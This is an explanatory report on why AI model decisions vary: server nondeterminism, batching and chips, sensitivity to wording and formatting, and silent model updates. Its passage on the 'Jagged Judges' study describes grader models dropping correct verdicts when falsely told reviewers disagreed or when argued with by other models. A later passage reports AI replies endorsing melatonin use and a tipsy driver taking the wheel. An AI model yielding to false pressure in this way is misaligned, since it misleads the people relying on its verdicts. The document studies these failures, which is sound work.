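These results come from older models and a hard test. The two answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so near-ties were more common than in a typical set of cases. In the main runs Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so the order, rather than chance, may have caused some of the reversals. The large drop at zero still suggests that deliberate randomness caused most of the variation and something else caused the rest. Users of many current models can no longer make that comparison.

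### Fourteen commercial deployments

The most thorough test on current models comes from medical regulation. Before a company can sell a medical device, experts must check the device's documents against a long list of requirements and record their findings. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested language models on preparing such checks from public documents about blood glucose meters. For each requirement, a model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a short reason, and quote the passages it relied on.

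Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services, usually the developer's own and a cloud company's. This made 14 deployments, where a deployment is a model running with one service's hardware and settings. Each deployment received the same 70 prompts five times on one day and five times on the next. The prompts ranged from about 12,000 to 500,000 characters, and every repeat was byte-for-byte identical.

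No deployment returned the same text every time, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label, 10 of them within a single day. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which the five runs of the first day differed. The first figure in each pair is for the developer's own service and the second is for the alternative: Microsoft's Azure for OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock for Anthropic and Google's Agent Platform for Google.

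| Model | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |

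GPT-6 Luna on Azure had the highest flip rate in a day, at 18 of 70 prompts, or 26 percent. A prompt counted as a flip if even one of its five runs disagreed with the others. Two randomly chosen runs of the same prompt gave different labels less often, about 14 percent of the time for that deployment and 8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

Many of the changes were between a definite answer and "Cannot determine", which is less alarming than a reversal. All of Claude Haiku 5.5's changes were of this kind. But GPT-6 Astra switched directly between "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" on seven of the ten prompts where it changed its label on Azure.

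In one case Claude Opus 5.5 gave all three possible labels in five runs on the same day. The requirement was that a study include at least two meters and take at least ten measurements with each meter at each glucose level. One run quoted a study of the meters' precision, which had used ten meters, and answered "Satisfied". Another quoted a study of substances that interfere with the reading, found too few measurements and answered "Not satisfied". The other three answered "Cannot determine". The disagreement began when the model chose which part of the document to rely on, before it chose a label.

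In 12 of the 14 deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the label did. Even when Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the same label five times, it often cited different evidence. On Anthropic's own service, this happened on 30 of the 57 prompts whose label did not change. An expert checking the model's work reads the evidence as well as the label, so two experts with the same file and the same label could still be checking different passages.

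### Settings that users cannot control

Common advice is to set the temperature to zero. Eight of the 14 deployments rejected that setting and ran at their default. Google's four accepted it, but according to the company's documentation, it has no effect on its models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero. All eight OpenAI and Google deployments accepted a fixed seed, but the answers from all eight still varied.

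It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the variation came from batches and rounding and how much from ordinary random choice. Suzuki measured the services from outside, as a customer would, and does not attribute the variation to a cause. For the benefit office, the cause may matter less than being unable to switch the variation off.

Suzuki also tried to reduce the variation by limiting the models' reasoning and by shortening the prompts. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives near-ties more chances to occur. Suzuki turned this reasoning down to the minimum on the eight deployments that allowed it, but the number of prompts with a changed label rose on seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna, it rose from 14 to 42 on OpenAI's service and from 18 to 43 on Azure. So the reasoning may have made the labels steadier, even though it made the texts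 longer. Shorter prompts helped somewhat. When the models received only six relevant passages instead of whole documents, no deployment changed its label on more than seven of 49 prompts in a day, but only three returned every text unchanged.

The service mattered for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. With the same version and settings, it changed its label on four prompts through Anthropic's own service and on none through Amazon's, which could easily be chance. The differences in cited passages (11 against one) and full text (31 against two) are probably not chance. A buyer who tested the model on one service would have learned little about how it behaved on the other.

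On any one day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs, so it would have looked perfectly repeatable in a one-day test. But its label changed from one day to the next on one prompt through one service and on two prompts through the other, even though the model's name and version stayed the same.

Suzuki did not measure whether any label was correct, so a deployment that varied less was not necessarily better. Five identical runs also cannot show that a deployment never changes its answer. Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic system for this kind of assessment and has applied for a patent on it, so Suzuki has a commercial interest in finding that other services vary. The amount of variation may well differ for other documents and questions, but its existence is easier to accept because anyone with an account can check by sending the same request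 twice.

### The same model on a private server

Suzuki also ran the 70 prompts on the 31-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4, which anyone can download, using a single rented chip with batch invariance switched on. The model produced 700 outputs over the two days, and all outputs for the same prompt were identical to the last character.

A private server that handles one request at a time might give repeatable outputs even without batch invariance, so Suzuki then sent eight requests at once. The outputs still matched with batch invariance on, but with it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five, or 7 percent. Because the temperature was zero throughout and only one setting differed, this is the clearest evidence that batching can change a decision as well as its wording. The flip rate is lower than most of the commercial figures, though it comes from one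 model and one server.

Suzuki next ran a larger set of 776 assessments on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 and then, with the same software and settings, on an Nvidia H100. The label changed in 34 of them. In some cases the change of chip had already affected how the system read scanned pages or chose which passages to show the model. But the label also changed in 30 of the 650 assessments (almost 5 percent) in which the model received exactly the same prompt on both chips. A run on a second H100 eleven days later produced exactly the same results as the run on the first.

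Each chip always produced the same answer to the same request, but the answers sometimes differed between the two chips. If two branches of the benefit office ran the same model on different chips, each branch could pass any test of repeatability, yet the two could still reach different decisions on about one file in 22 because of a chip the claimant did not choose.

### What it costs to get the same answer

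The most direct remedy is batch invariance, which means making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. This gives up some of the shortcuts that make batching fast. In an early test by Thinking Machines Lab, a small model needed 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with batch invariance, and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how the makers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on that work, and it reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent. In their tests, one prompt that had produced up to 18 different texts in 50 tries produced only one in the new mode. They recommended the mode mainly for debugging and for experiments that other people need to reproduce. Suzuki's concurrent runs took 18 percent longer.

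The penalty can be worse on a shared server, because batch invariance slows every request in the batch, even those that don't need it. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole server switched to the slower method and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server work in the usual way and checks the result afterwards:

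1. The server generates a block of tokens, typically 32 to 64, in whatever batches are convenient.
2. It recomputes the block in a batch of fixed size, which always adds in the same order.
3. If the two versions match, it releases the tokens to the user.
4. If they first differ at the tenth token, say, it keeps the first nine, takes the tenth from the check, discards the rest and carries on from there.

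The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the check, so that old rounding differences cannot affect later tokens. Checking a block takes much less time than generating it, because the chip can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. More than half of the requests needed no correction. When one request in 11 had to be deterministic, the server produced 911 tokens a second, within 3 percent of its normal speed.

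Gond and colleagues measured the speed of LLM-42 on only one small model. Their prototype briefly stops all other requests while it checks a block, and it cannot reuse work from earlier requests that begin with the same text, though commercial servers often do. A large service could not use LLM-42 cheaply until these problems were solved. But LLM-42 still weakens the argument that determinism is too expensive, since a benefit office could use it for decisions and not for drafting letters.

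Neither method removes the need to record the configuration. Suzuki says the record should cover the model's weights, the instructions in the prompt, the version and settings of the serving software, and the type of chip with its drivers. For a model on a commercial service, it should also name the service. Some of the settings that matter are obscure, such as the limit on how much text the server processes in a single step. When Suzuki lowered this limit from 16,600 tokens to 4,096 and sent eight requests at a time, six of the 776 labels changed in one run and eight in another, even with batch invariance switched on.

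All of this works only if the office runs the model itself or can make its supplier do these things. In practice, that limits the office to models with downloadable weights. The office would also have to keep the old software and perhaps the old chips. Makers of medical devices must keep their technical documents for at least ten years. That may be longer than a type of chip stays on sale, and it is far longer than most commercial services keep a model version available.

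### Does a single answer hide a close case?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that determinism is the wrong goal, because a language model holds a range of possible answers with different probabilities and a server that always prints the same one hides the rest. They want the spread of answers to be stable from one server to another and visible to users, and they do not defend variation caused by rounding errors.

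Suppose the model gives "grant" a probability of 50.1 percent and "refuse" 49.9 percent on one claimant's file, and gives "grant" 99.9 percent on another's. If the office ran each file 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, it would expect about 499 refusals for the first claimant and one for the second. At temperature zero, with batch invariance, both claimants would get 1,000 grants, so the decisions would not show how close the first case was. But the raw score for "grant" exceeds the score for "refuse" by only about 0.004 on the first file, compared with 6.9 on the second. Moving to another type of chip could therefore easily reverse the first decision, but would almost certainly not affect the second.

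A third claimant, with the figures reversed at 49.9 to 50.1, would be refused every time. If that person appealed and a tribunal ran the file again, it might take the second refusal as confirmation, though the rerun would show only that the system gives the same output for the same file. On a less consistent system, the second run might have produced a grant, giving someone a reason to look at the file.

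Joshi and colleagues make the same point about testing models for dangerous behaviour. If a model has a 1 percent chance of giving a harmful answer to some request, tests at temperature zero will probably never find that answer, but users who run the model at a higher temperature will find it.

The objection is right about what a single answer leaves out, but an auditor who reviews a decision two years later needs to know what the official saw. If the system's answers vary and it now gives a different one, the auditor cannot tell whether someone altered the record, the supplier changed the model, or the difference is just normal variation. A stored copy of the output helps, but as Suzuki argues, it cannot show that the approved system would still produce the same answer. With a deterministic system, the auditor can find out by running the file again. Determinism also lets the office list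 every decision that a planned change would affect, because any difference must come from the change.

The two demands are easier to reconcile than the argument suggests, because a deterministic server can save the probabilities along with the decision. Fu and colleagues think the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how exposed a case is to a change of answer. That would work best for a model that answers in one word. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it may give the last word a probability close to 1 even though the near-tie came many sentences earlier, as when Claude Opus 5.5 turned to one study of the meters or another.

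The office could instead run the file 100 times with 100 different seeds. The LMSYS software makes each run repeatable even above temperature zero, so if 52 runs ended in a grant, the office could record that result and an auditor could later reproduce all 100. The 52 percent would measure how consistently the model decides the file, not whether the decision is right, so it would not be the claimant's chance of being entitled to the benefit. The office could use such results to choose which files to pass to an official, but the outcome on those files would again depend on which official handled them.

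## How formatting, wording and order change a model's decision

A deterministic program always makes the same decision on the same file, but it may decide differently if a doctor's secretary retypes a letter in that file. Determinism does not require the decision on the original file, *f(x)*, to match the decision on the retyped one, *f(x′)*. For example, a program that grants a benefit only when the file has an even number of characters is deterministic. One extra space could make the program refuse the claimant, and it would refuse again on every rerun.

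Stability under rewording also requires that *f(x′)* = *f(x)* for every *x′* that presents the same evidence as *x*. No server setting can guarantee this, because temperature zero and batch invariance only affect how a server processes a given text. Whether a model meets the condition depends on its training, and the only practical way to find out is to change the text and check whether the decision changes.

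The text can vary in the claimants' documents or in the office's instructions to the model. Claimants' documents differ in spelling, tone and layout, so a model that reacts to these will treat people with the same injury differently. The instructions can be the same for everyone, but if decisions depend on how an official phrased them, some claimants lose only because the official didn't choose different words. Most researchers vary the instructions, which are easier to rewrite without altering the facts of a case.

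### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Researchers report the effect of a change in format in two ways. The spread of accuracy is the gap between the best and worst accuracy across the formats tested. The flip rate for two formats is

flip rate = (number of cases where *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*) / (number of cases)

With more than two formats, a tester can either average the share of changed decisions across pairs of formats or count every case whose decision changed at least once. Adding formats can raise that count but never lower it.

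The flip rate can be high even when the spread in accuracy is small. Suppose a model gets *b* cases out of *n* right only in the first format and *c* right only in the second. The two accuracies differ by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, but the model switches between right and wrong on (*b* + *c*)/*n* of the cases, which is the flip rate for yes-or-no decisions. With more than two possible answers, the flip rate can be higher, because one wrong answer can replace another.

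In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 past questions from the LSAT, the multiple-choice admission test for American law schools. The models saw each question first with its five answer choices in their original order and then with the choices shuffled. All eight were reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The table shows results for four of them.

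| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

The order of the answers had no apparent effect on QwQ-32B's accuracy, although its results on 64 questions changed between right and wrong. The last two models are small ones that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of a much larger model. Their accuracy moved by less than one point, but their results changed on at least a quarter of the questions.

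Shuffling may not have caused these changes. Ku also asked each model every question five times in the same form. The two DeepSeek models gave the same answer all five times on only 45 and 35 percent of the questions, so randomness alone could explain all the changes in their rows. A flip rate for rewording therefore means little unless the tester also reports the flip rate for repeating the same question unchanged.

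### How much of the effect comes from the scoring

Early studies mostly reported how much a model's results varied between prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that included a few worked examples. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. The sensitivity remained in larger models, with more worked examples, and after instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions). A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so testers could not solve the problem by agreeing on one format.

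*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how testers score the answers. Many tests use a program that either searches the written answer for an exact pattern or ignores it and compares the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of options. If a prompt leads the model to write "oxygen" when the program is looking for the letter B, the program marks a correct answer wrong.

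The study tested 12 prompt templates on seven models and six sets of questions, at temperature zero. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a grader model compared each answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. This is good evidence that some of the alarming early figures came from the scoring method, though LLaMA-2-13B was not among the models tested.

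Stable accuracy is weaker evidence that individual answers stay the same. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. Only 73 percent of the questions were either right every time or wrong every time. The figure was 86 percent on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy had hardly moved, so about one question in seven switched between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set, it was 52 percent. The researchers describe this variation as minimal. A single rewording would change fewer answers than 11 rewordings, but a benefit office would still want to know about a change that affected one file in seven.

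Rewording the question itself, not just the template around it, can also change a model's answer. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two small models lost between 6 and 10 points of accuracy on reworded science questions, even at temperature zero. A minority of the changes were from wrong to right. However, another model wrote the new versions, and some of them altered the meaning, so faulty rewording may explain part of the loss.

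Larger models do seem to be less sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 downloadable models and found that sensitivity fell with size, fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) and worked examples in the prompt. The study measured changes in how parts of the prompt combine to produce the model's score for an answer, so its results can't be converted into flip rates. The results don't contradict the 2023 finding, because size, fine-tuning and worked examples can reduce sensitivity without removing it.

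### Strong models on questions with a right answer

Ku's study also shows that the effect has shrunk in strong models. It compared three prompts: a plain request for the answer, a long prompt that cast the model as an expert instructor and gave it instructions for reasoning, and one that required a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, respectively, on the 1,037 questions. For both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, statistical tests showed that accuracy under any two prompts was equivalent to within two percentage points.

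When accuracy is this high, few answers can have changed between right and wrong. GPT-5 got 12 questions wrong with the plain prompt and at most 15 with either of the others. An answer that was right under the plain prompt and wrong under another, or the reverse, counts as an error for one of the two prompts, so at most 12 + 15 = 27 answers changed this way, or 2.6 percent.

A statistic that Ku reports, Cochran's Q, narrows this further. For three prompts with *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* wrong answers,

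Q = [(*w₁* − *w₂*)² + (*w₁* − *w₃*)² + (*w₂* − *w₃*)²] / *m*

where *m* is the number of questions that were right under some prompts and wrong under others. Ku reports Q = 0.93 for GPT-5. The only whole numbers that fit this and the rounded accuracies are 12, 14 and 15 wrong answers, which make the top line 4 + 9 + 1 = 14 and *m* = 15. Across all three prompts, then, only 1.4 percent of the questions changed. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B gives nearly 400 questions, or 38 percent, although its accuracy stayed between 56.6 and 57.9 percent.

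GPT-5 dates from 2025, and stronger models have since appeared. The models might have seen these older questions in training, but GPT-5 scored the same under all three prompts on a newer test of 77 questions that none of the models could have seen. A more important limitation is that Ku never reworded the questions themselves. Every LSAT question also has one answer that the examiners consider correct, while a benefit office has to judge, for example, how much a back injury limits someone's work.

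### Typos and tone in patient messages

Medical advice is closer to the office's situation, because patients describe their condition in their own words. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took 208 cases, made up of messages about cancer care and health questions from Reddit, and altered them in ways that should not affect treatment. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changed the capitalisation, or made the tone more uncertain or more colourful. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or receive a test or other resource.

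Advice about managing at home changed most. Typos raised the rate of changed recommendations by about 7 percentage points, extra spaces by about 6 and colourful language by about 13. For advice about visits, the increases were about 3, 1 and 5 points. The changes often meant less care for the patient. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7 percent more errors for female patients than for male ones.

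A language model rewrote the messages to change their tone, and it may also have changed some of the medical content. The typos and spaces do not have this problem, because a simple program inserted them. The typo and spacing results are therefore the clearest evidence that a model can react to how a person types, though the four models are now old.

A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested ten physicians as well as five models on the same kinds of cases. It treated the majority view of three physicians on the original version of each case as correct. GPT-4o scored 91.7 percent on the originals, slightly above the individual physicians' 90.5 percent, but its score fell 10 points when the tone became colourful.

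The rewriting might have changed the case itself, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across two changes of tone and two changes to the patient's stated gender, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, lost only 1.3 points, although it had been the least accurate before the changes. Some of the changed advice must have gone from wrong to right, so the flip rates are probably higher than these net losses.

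The physicians' accuracy barely changed on these cases, but comparing it with the models' accuracy is unfair to the models, because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians' majority answer did not change. The analysis does show that the models often changed their advice where most doctors saw no reason to. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also reports that changes in gender and style affected models' treatment advice more than that of human annotators.

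### Rephrased instructions for grader models

Grader models do a job more like the benefit office's, since they read a text, apply a standard to it and return a verdict. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models grading instructions, each worded in five ways, with the temperature set almost to zero. For example, one version asked whether a reply was "understandable", and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend".

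They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Rewording the instructions reduced agreement much more than repeating them did. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When they repeated the same instructions five times, kappa was 0.89. When they reworded the instructions, it fell to 0.40 on average across the main tasks, and another overall figure in the paper is as low as 0.24.

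Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can be low even when few verdicts changed. If 95 percent of the verdicts under each of two wordings are "yes", chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5 percent of cases (0.95² + 0.05²). Two wordings that agree on 92.5 percent would then have a kappa of only about 0.21. On yes-or-no tasks, the verdict from the original wording matched the majority verdict of the five versions 94.7 percent of the time, compared with only 44 percent on tasks with a scale of five or ten points. Wording is therefore less of a problem for an office that asks for "grant" or "refuse" than for one that asks for a score out of ten.

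Some of the rewordings may also have changed the task. When Subasic and colleagues asked people whether pairs of instructions required the same evaluation, the average score was 76 out of 100. A reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful human grader might answer differently when asked about each. The researchers also measured how far a newer model, GPT-5.1, agreed with GPT-4o, but this does not show whether GPT-5.1's own verdicts were more stable.

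### Order, repetition and pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tests models with changes that carry no information, which avoids altering the meaning of a request. In one test, the researchers added 64 random characters to the instructions and told the model to ignore them. In another, they swapped the order of two opposing arguments. They also repeated some requests unchanged. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI graded material such as unsafe replies, toxic statements and political answers. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the service allowed it.

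Plain repetition changed between 1.1 and 11.7 percent of the verdicts, depending on the model. With the random characters, the range was 2.4 to 11.8 percent. All nine models changed their verdicts more often with the characters, but the difference was usually only a percentage point or two. Changing the order affected 1.9 to 6.4 percent of verdicts, and for five of the nine models it had less effect than repetition. These figures exclude one-point changes on scales from 1 to 5.

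Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found much larger order effects when they asked models to compare two answers, then swapped the answers and asked again. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Both answers in these cases came from the same model, so they were often close in quality. The inconsistencies also included changes from "equal" to a preference and changes caused by ordinary randomness. The figure therefore reflects how the models handle near-ties more than the effect of order alone.

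The Meta researchers also challenged the models' verdicts. For example, they falsely told a model that three independent reviewers disagreed with it, and repeated the claim for up to ten turns. Such challenges changed 19 to 71 percent of verdicts, depending on the task. The researchers then had three of the nine models argue for the opposite verdict. Each argued against all nine models, including itself. At least one of the three succeeded on 62 to 91 percent of the items. Where a correct answer was known, most successful challenges moved the verdict away from it.

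Unlike a change in layout, a report that three reviewers disagreed would be relevant evidence if it were true. The researchers had also chosen borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the false claim about reviewers changed 16 percent of verdicts, compared with 29 percent on the borderline items, but models that argued with the grader succeeded about as often on both. Most grader models give one verdict and never receive a challenge. A benefit office that let claimants argue with its model would have more reason to worry, because persistent claimants might do better than others with the same evidence.

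### One rule alone, or one rule among 57

An office can also change a decision by asking the model about each condition for the benefit separately instead of listing all the conditions and asking for one overall answer. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They had six grader models check 500 conversations between users and AI systems against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models.

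A parent asked an AI whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI said that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this reply against only one of 57 rules, the one on giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 together. Liao and colleagues also describe an AI reply that told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, found that this reply broke the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked the full list.

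If breaking any one rule breaks the whole set, the overall verdict should be "violation" whenever a separate check of any single rule finds a violation. The researchers counted a conversation as inconsistent when the overall verdict did not match the separate checks. The inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30 percent with two rules to 40–80 percent with all 57.

Part of that rise could come from false alarms accumulating across rules. Suppose a model wrongly reports a violation in 2 percent of separate checks, and these errors are independent. With two rules, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98² = 4 percent. With 57 rules, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁷, or 68 percent. A model that made no such errors when it read the whole list would then appear very inconsistent, even though its whole-list verdicts were better than its separate checks.

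Liao and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison, where the models gave a verdict on every rule while reading the full list, and each verdict was compared with the one for the same rule alone. The difference was statistically significant for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the model, and the model was almost always more lenient when the rule was in the list. The models combined their verdicts on the individual rules almost perfectly, so the difference came from how they applied each rule in context.

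Many of the largest shifts were on style, such as being warm or concise. But the models also became more lenient on some of the rules that OpenAI ranks highest, including one about preventing imminent harm. So when AI developers use grader models to enforce a long list of rules, a rule that looked strict when tested alone may be weaker in use.

The study does not establish which verdict was right. Lawyers often read one provision in light of the others, and a model that does the same may be interpreting the rules sensibly. The researchers object that this happens inside the model, without anyone having decided how the rules should affect one another. Telling the models to go through the rules one by one made three of them more consistent and two less so. Training a model to make its two kinds of verdict agree worked better, as did rewriting the rules to state how they relate to one another.

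### Which cases change

Models might be stable on questions with a right answer and unstable on questions of judgment, which would reconcile these results. Several findings support this. In the study of reworded instructions, the average kappa was 0.69 when models checked whether an answer followed from the evidence, but only 0.26 when they judged the general quality of a conversation. In *Jagged Judges*, verdicts were most likely to change under pressure on items where the nine models had initially disagreed. Disagreement among humans had a smaller effect. On one safety dataset, the false claim about reviewers changed 37 percent of yes-or-no verdicts where the human annotators had been split, and 27 percent where they had been unanimous.

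But models can be inconsistent even when a question has a clear right answer. The small DeepSeek models changed their answers on more than a quarter of the LSAT questions, and Gemma-2 did so on about half of the GPQA questions. In the study of reworded instructions, the ranking of four models changed most often on a factual task, possibly because the four were close in accuracy.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked nine models what to deal with first in scenes such as a healthy dog standing in five centimetres of water beside an e-book reader that has just fallen in. Four human raters chose the object every time in 285 such scenes, although the researchers had screened the scenes partly for that preference. DeepSeek V4 Pro, asked four times about each scene, chose consistently in only 65 percent of them. It was consistent on 90 percent of a small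 comparison set with no living creature, and on 100 percent of another in which the person or animal was in real danger. These tests repeated the questions without rewording them, but they show that a model can be undecided about a choice people find easy.

A better explanation is that a model is sensitive mainly in cases that are close calls for that model. A case may be close because it has no clear right answer or because the model lacks the ability to find it. This would explain why GPT-5 was so stable on the LSAT when weaker models were not, and why stronger models could still be unstable on questions of taste or degree. It also means that a benefit office cannot find its unstable files by asking officials which ones are difficult, because the model's decision may change on a file that every official would decide the same way.

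## How updates and retraining change decisions on the same evidence

A benefit office that runs a deterministic server and puts every file into the same layout can still lack version stability, because its decisions could change when the supplier replaces the model. Updates often improve a model on average, but they can still change many individual decisions, some from right to wrong.

### What can change behind one name

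*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what a supplier can change without changing the model's name. The supplier can train the weights further, or store them with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. It can also change only the software around the weights, such as the safety filters, the amount of reasoning the model may do, or the router that sends each request to one model or another. Suzuki found that a new type of chip can also change decisions.

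The supplier can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each request. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model release notes*. Not all such changes are planned. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok chatbot ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

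Some model names are aliases, which the supplier can point at a new model at any time. OpenAI's chat-latest points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records new versions behind it in June, August and October 2026. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months. A pinned name always refers to one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that five documented pinned names. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the developer's published safety tests. Such verification is technically feasible, because the hosting company Replicate already labels each model with a code computed from its contents, which changes if the model does.

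Pinning also leaves parts of the system free to change. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind a model's name, but warns that the surrounding router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It left their names unchanged and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. A benefit office that sent the same scanned letter before and after the fix would have used two different systems under the same name.

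Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, but its schedule leaves only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4.1. GPT-5, which was stable on the LSAT questions, shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026, about fourteen months after that version's date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host.

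A claimant who appeals after two years may therefore find that nobody can rerun the claim on the model used to refuse it. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep an old model running. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models available again at some point. An office that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't depend on either company's plans.

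### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The June version of GPT-4 classified almost every number as not prime, so it did about as well as a program that always gives that answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

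The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that some of the tests measured changes in behaviour or format more than changes in ability. In the programming test, for example, the researchers ran each reply directly as code. The June version of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code, so a correct program could fail the test.

The results on prime numbers support part of this objection. When told to reason step by step, the March version of GPT-4 did so and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four. When Chen and colleagues asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0, a gap of about nine points, compared with 33 under the step-by-step prompt. Most of GPT-4's drop in accuracy on this task seems to have come from no longer writing out its reasoning.

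For people who rely on the answers, though, a change in a model's behavior can matter as much as a loss of ability. The change in accuracy also understates how many answers changed. In another task, the models counted the "happy numbers" in a range, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6 to 48.2 percent, but 77.2 percent of its answers changed. Randomness probably explains little of this. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that Chen and colleagues later reported how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again: 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time.

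Chauvin and colleagues point out that the 2023 study compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. The study therefore shows how much an announced update can change, but not whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

### Evidence of change under the same name

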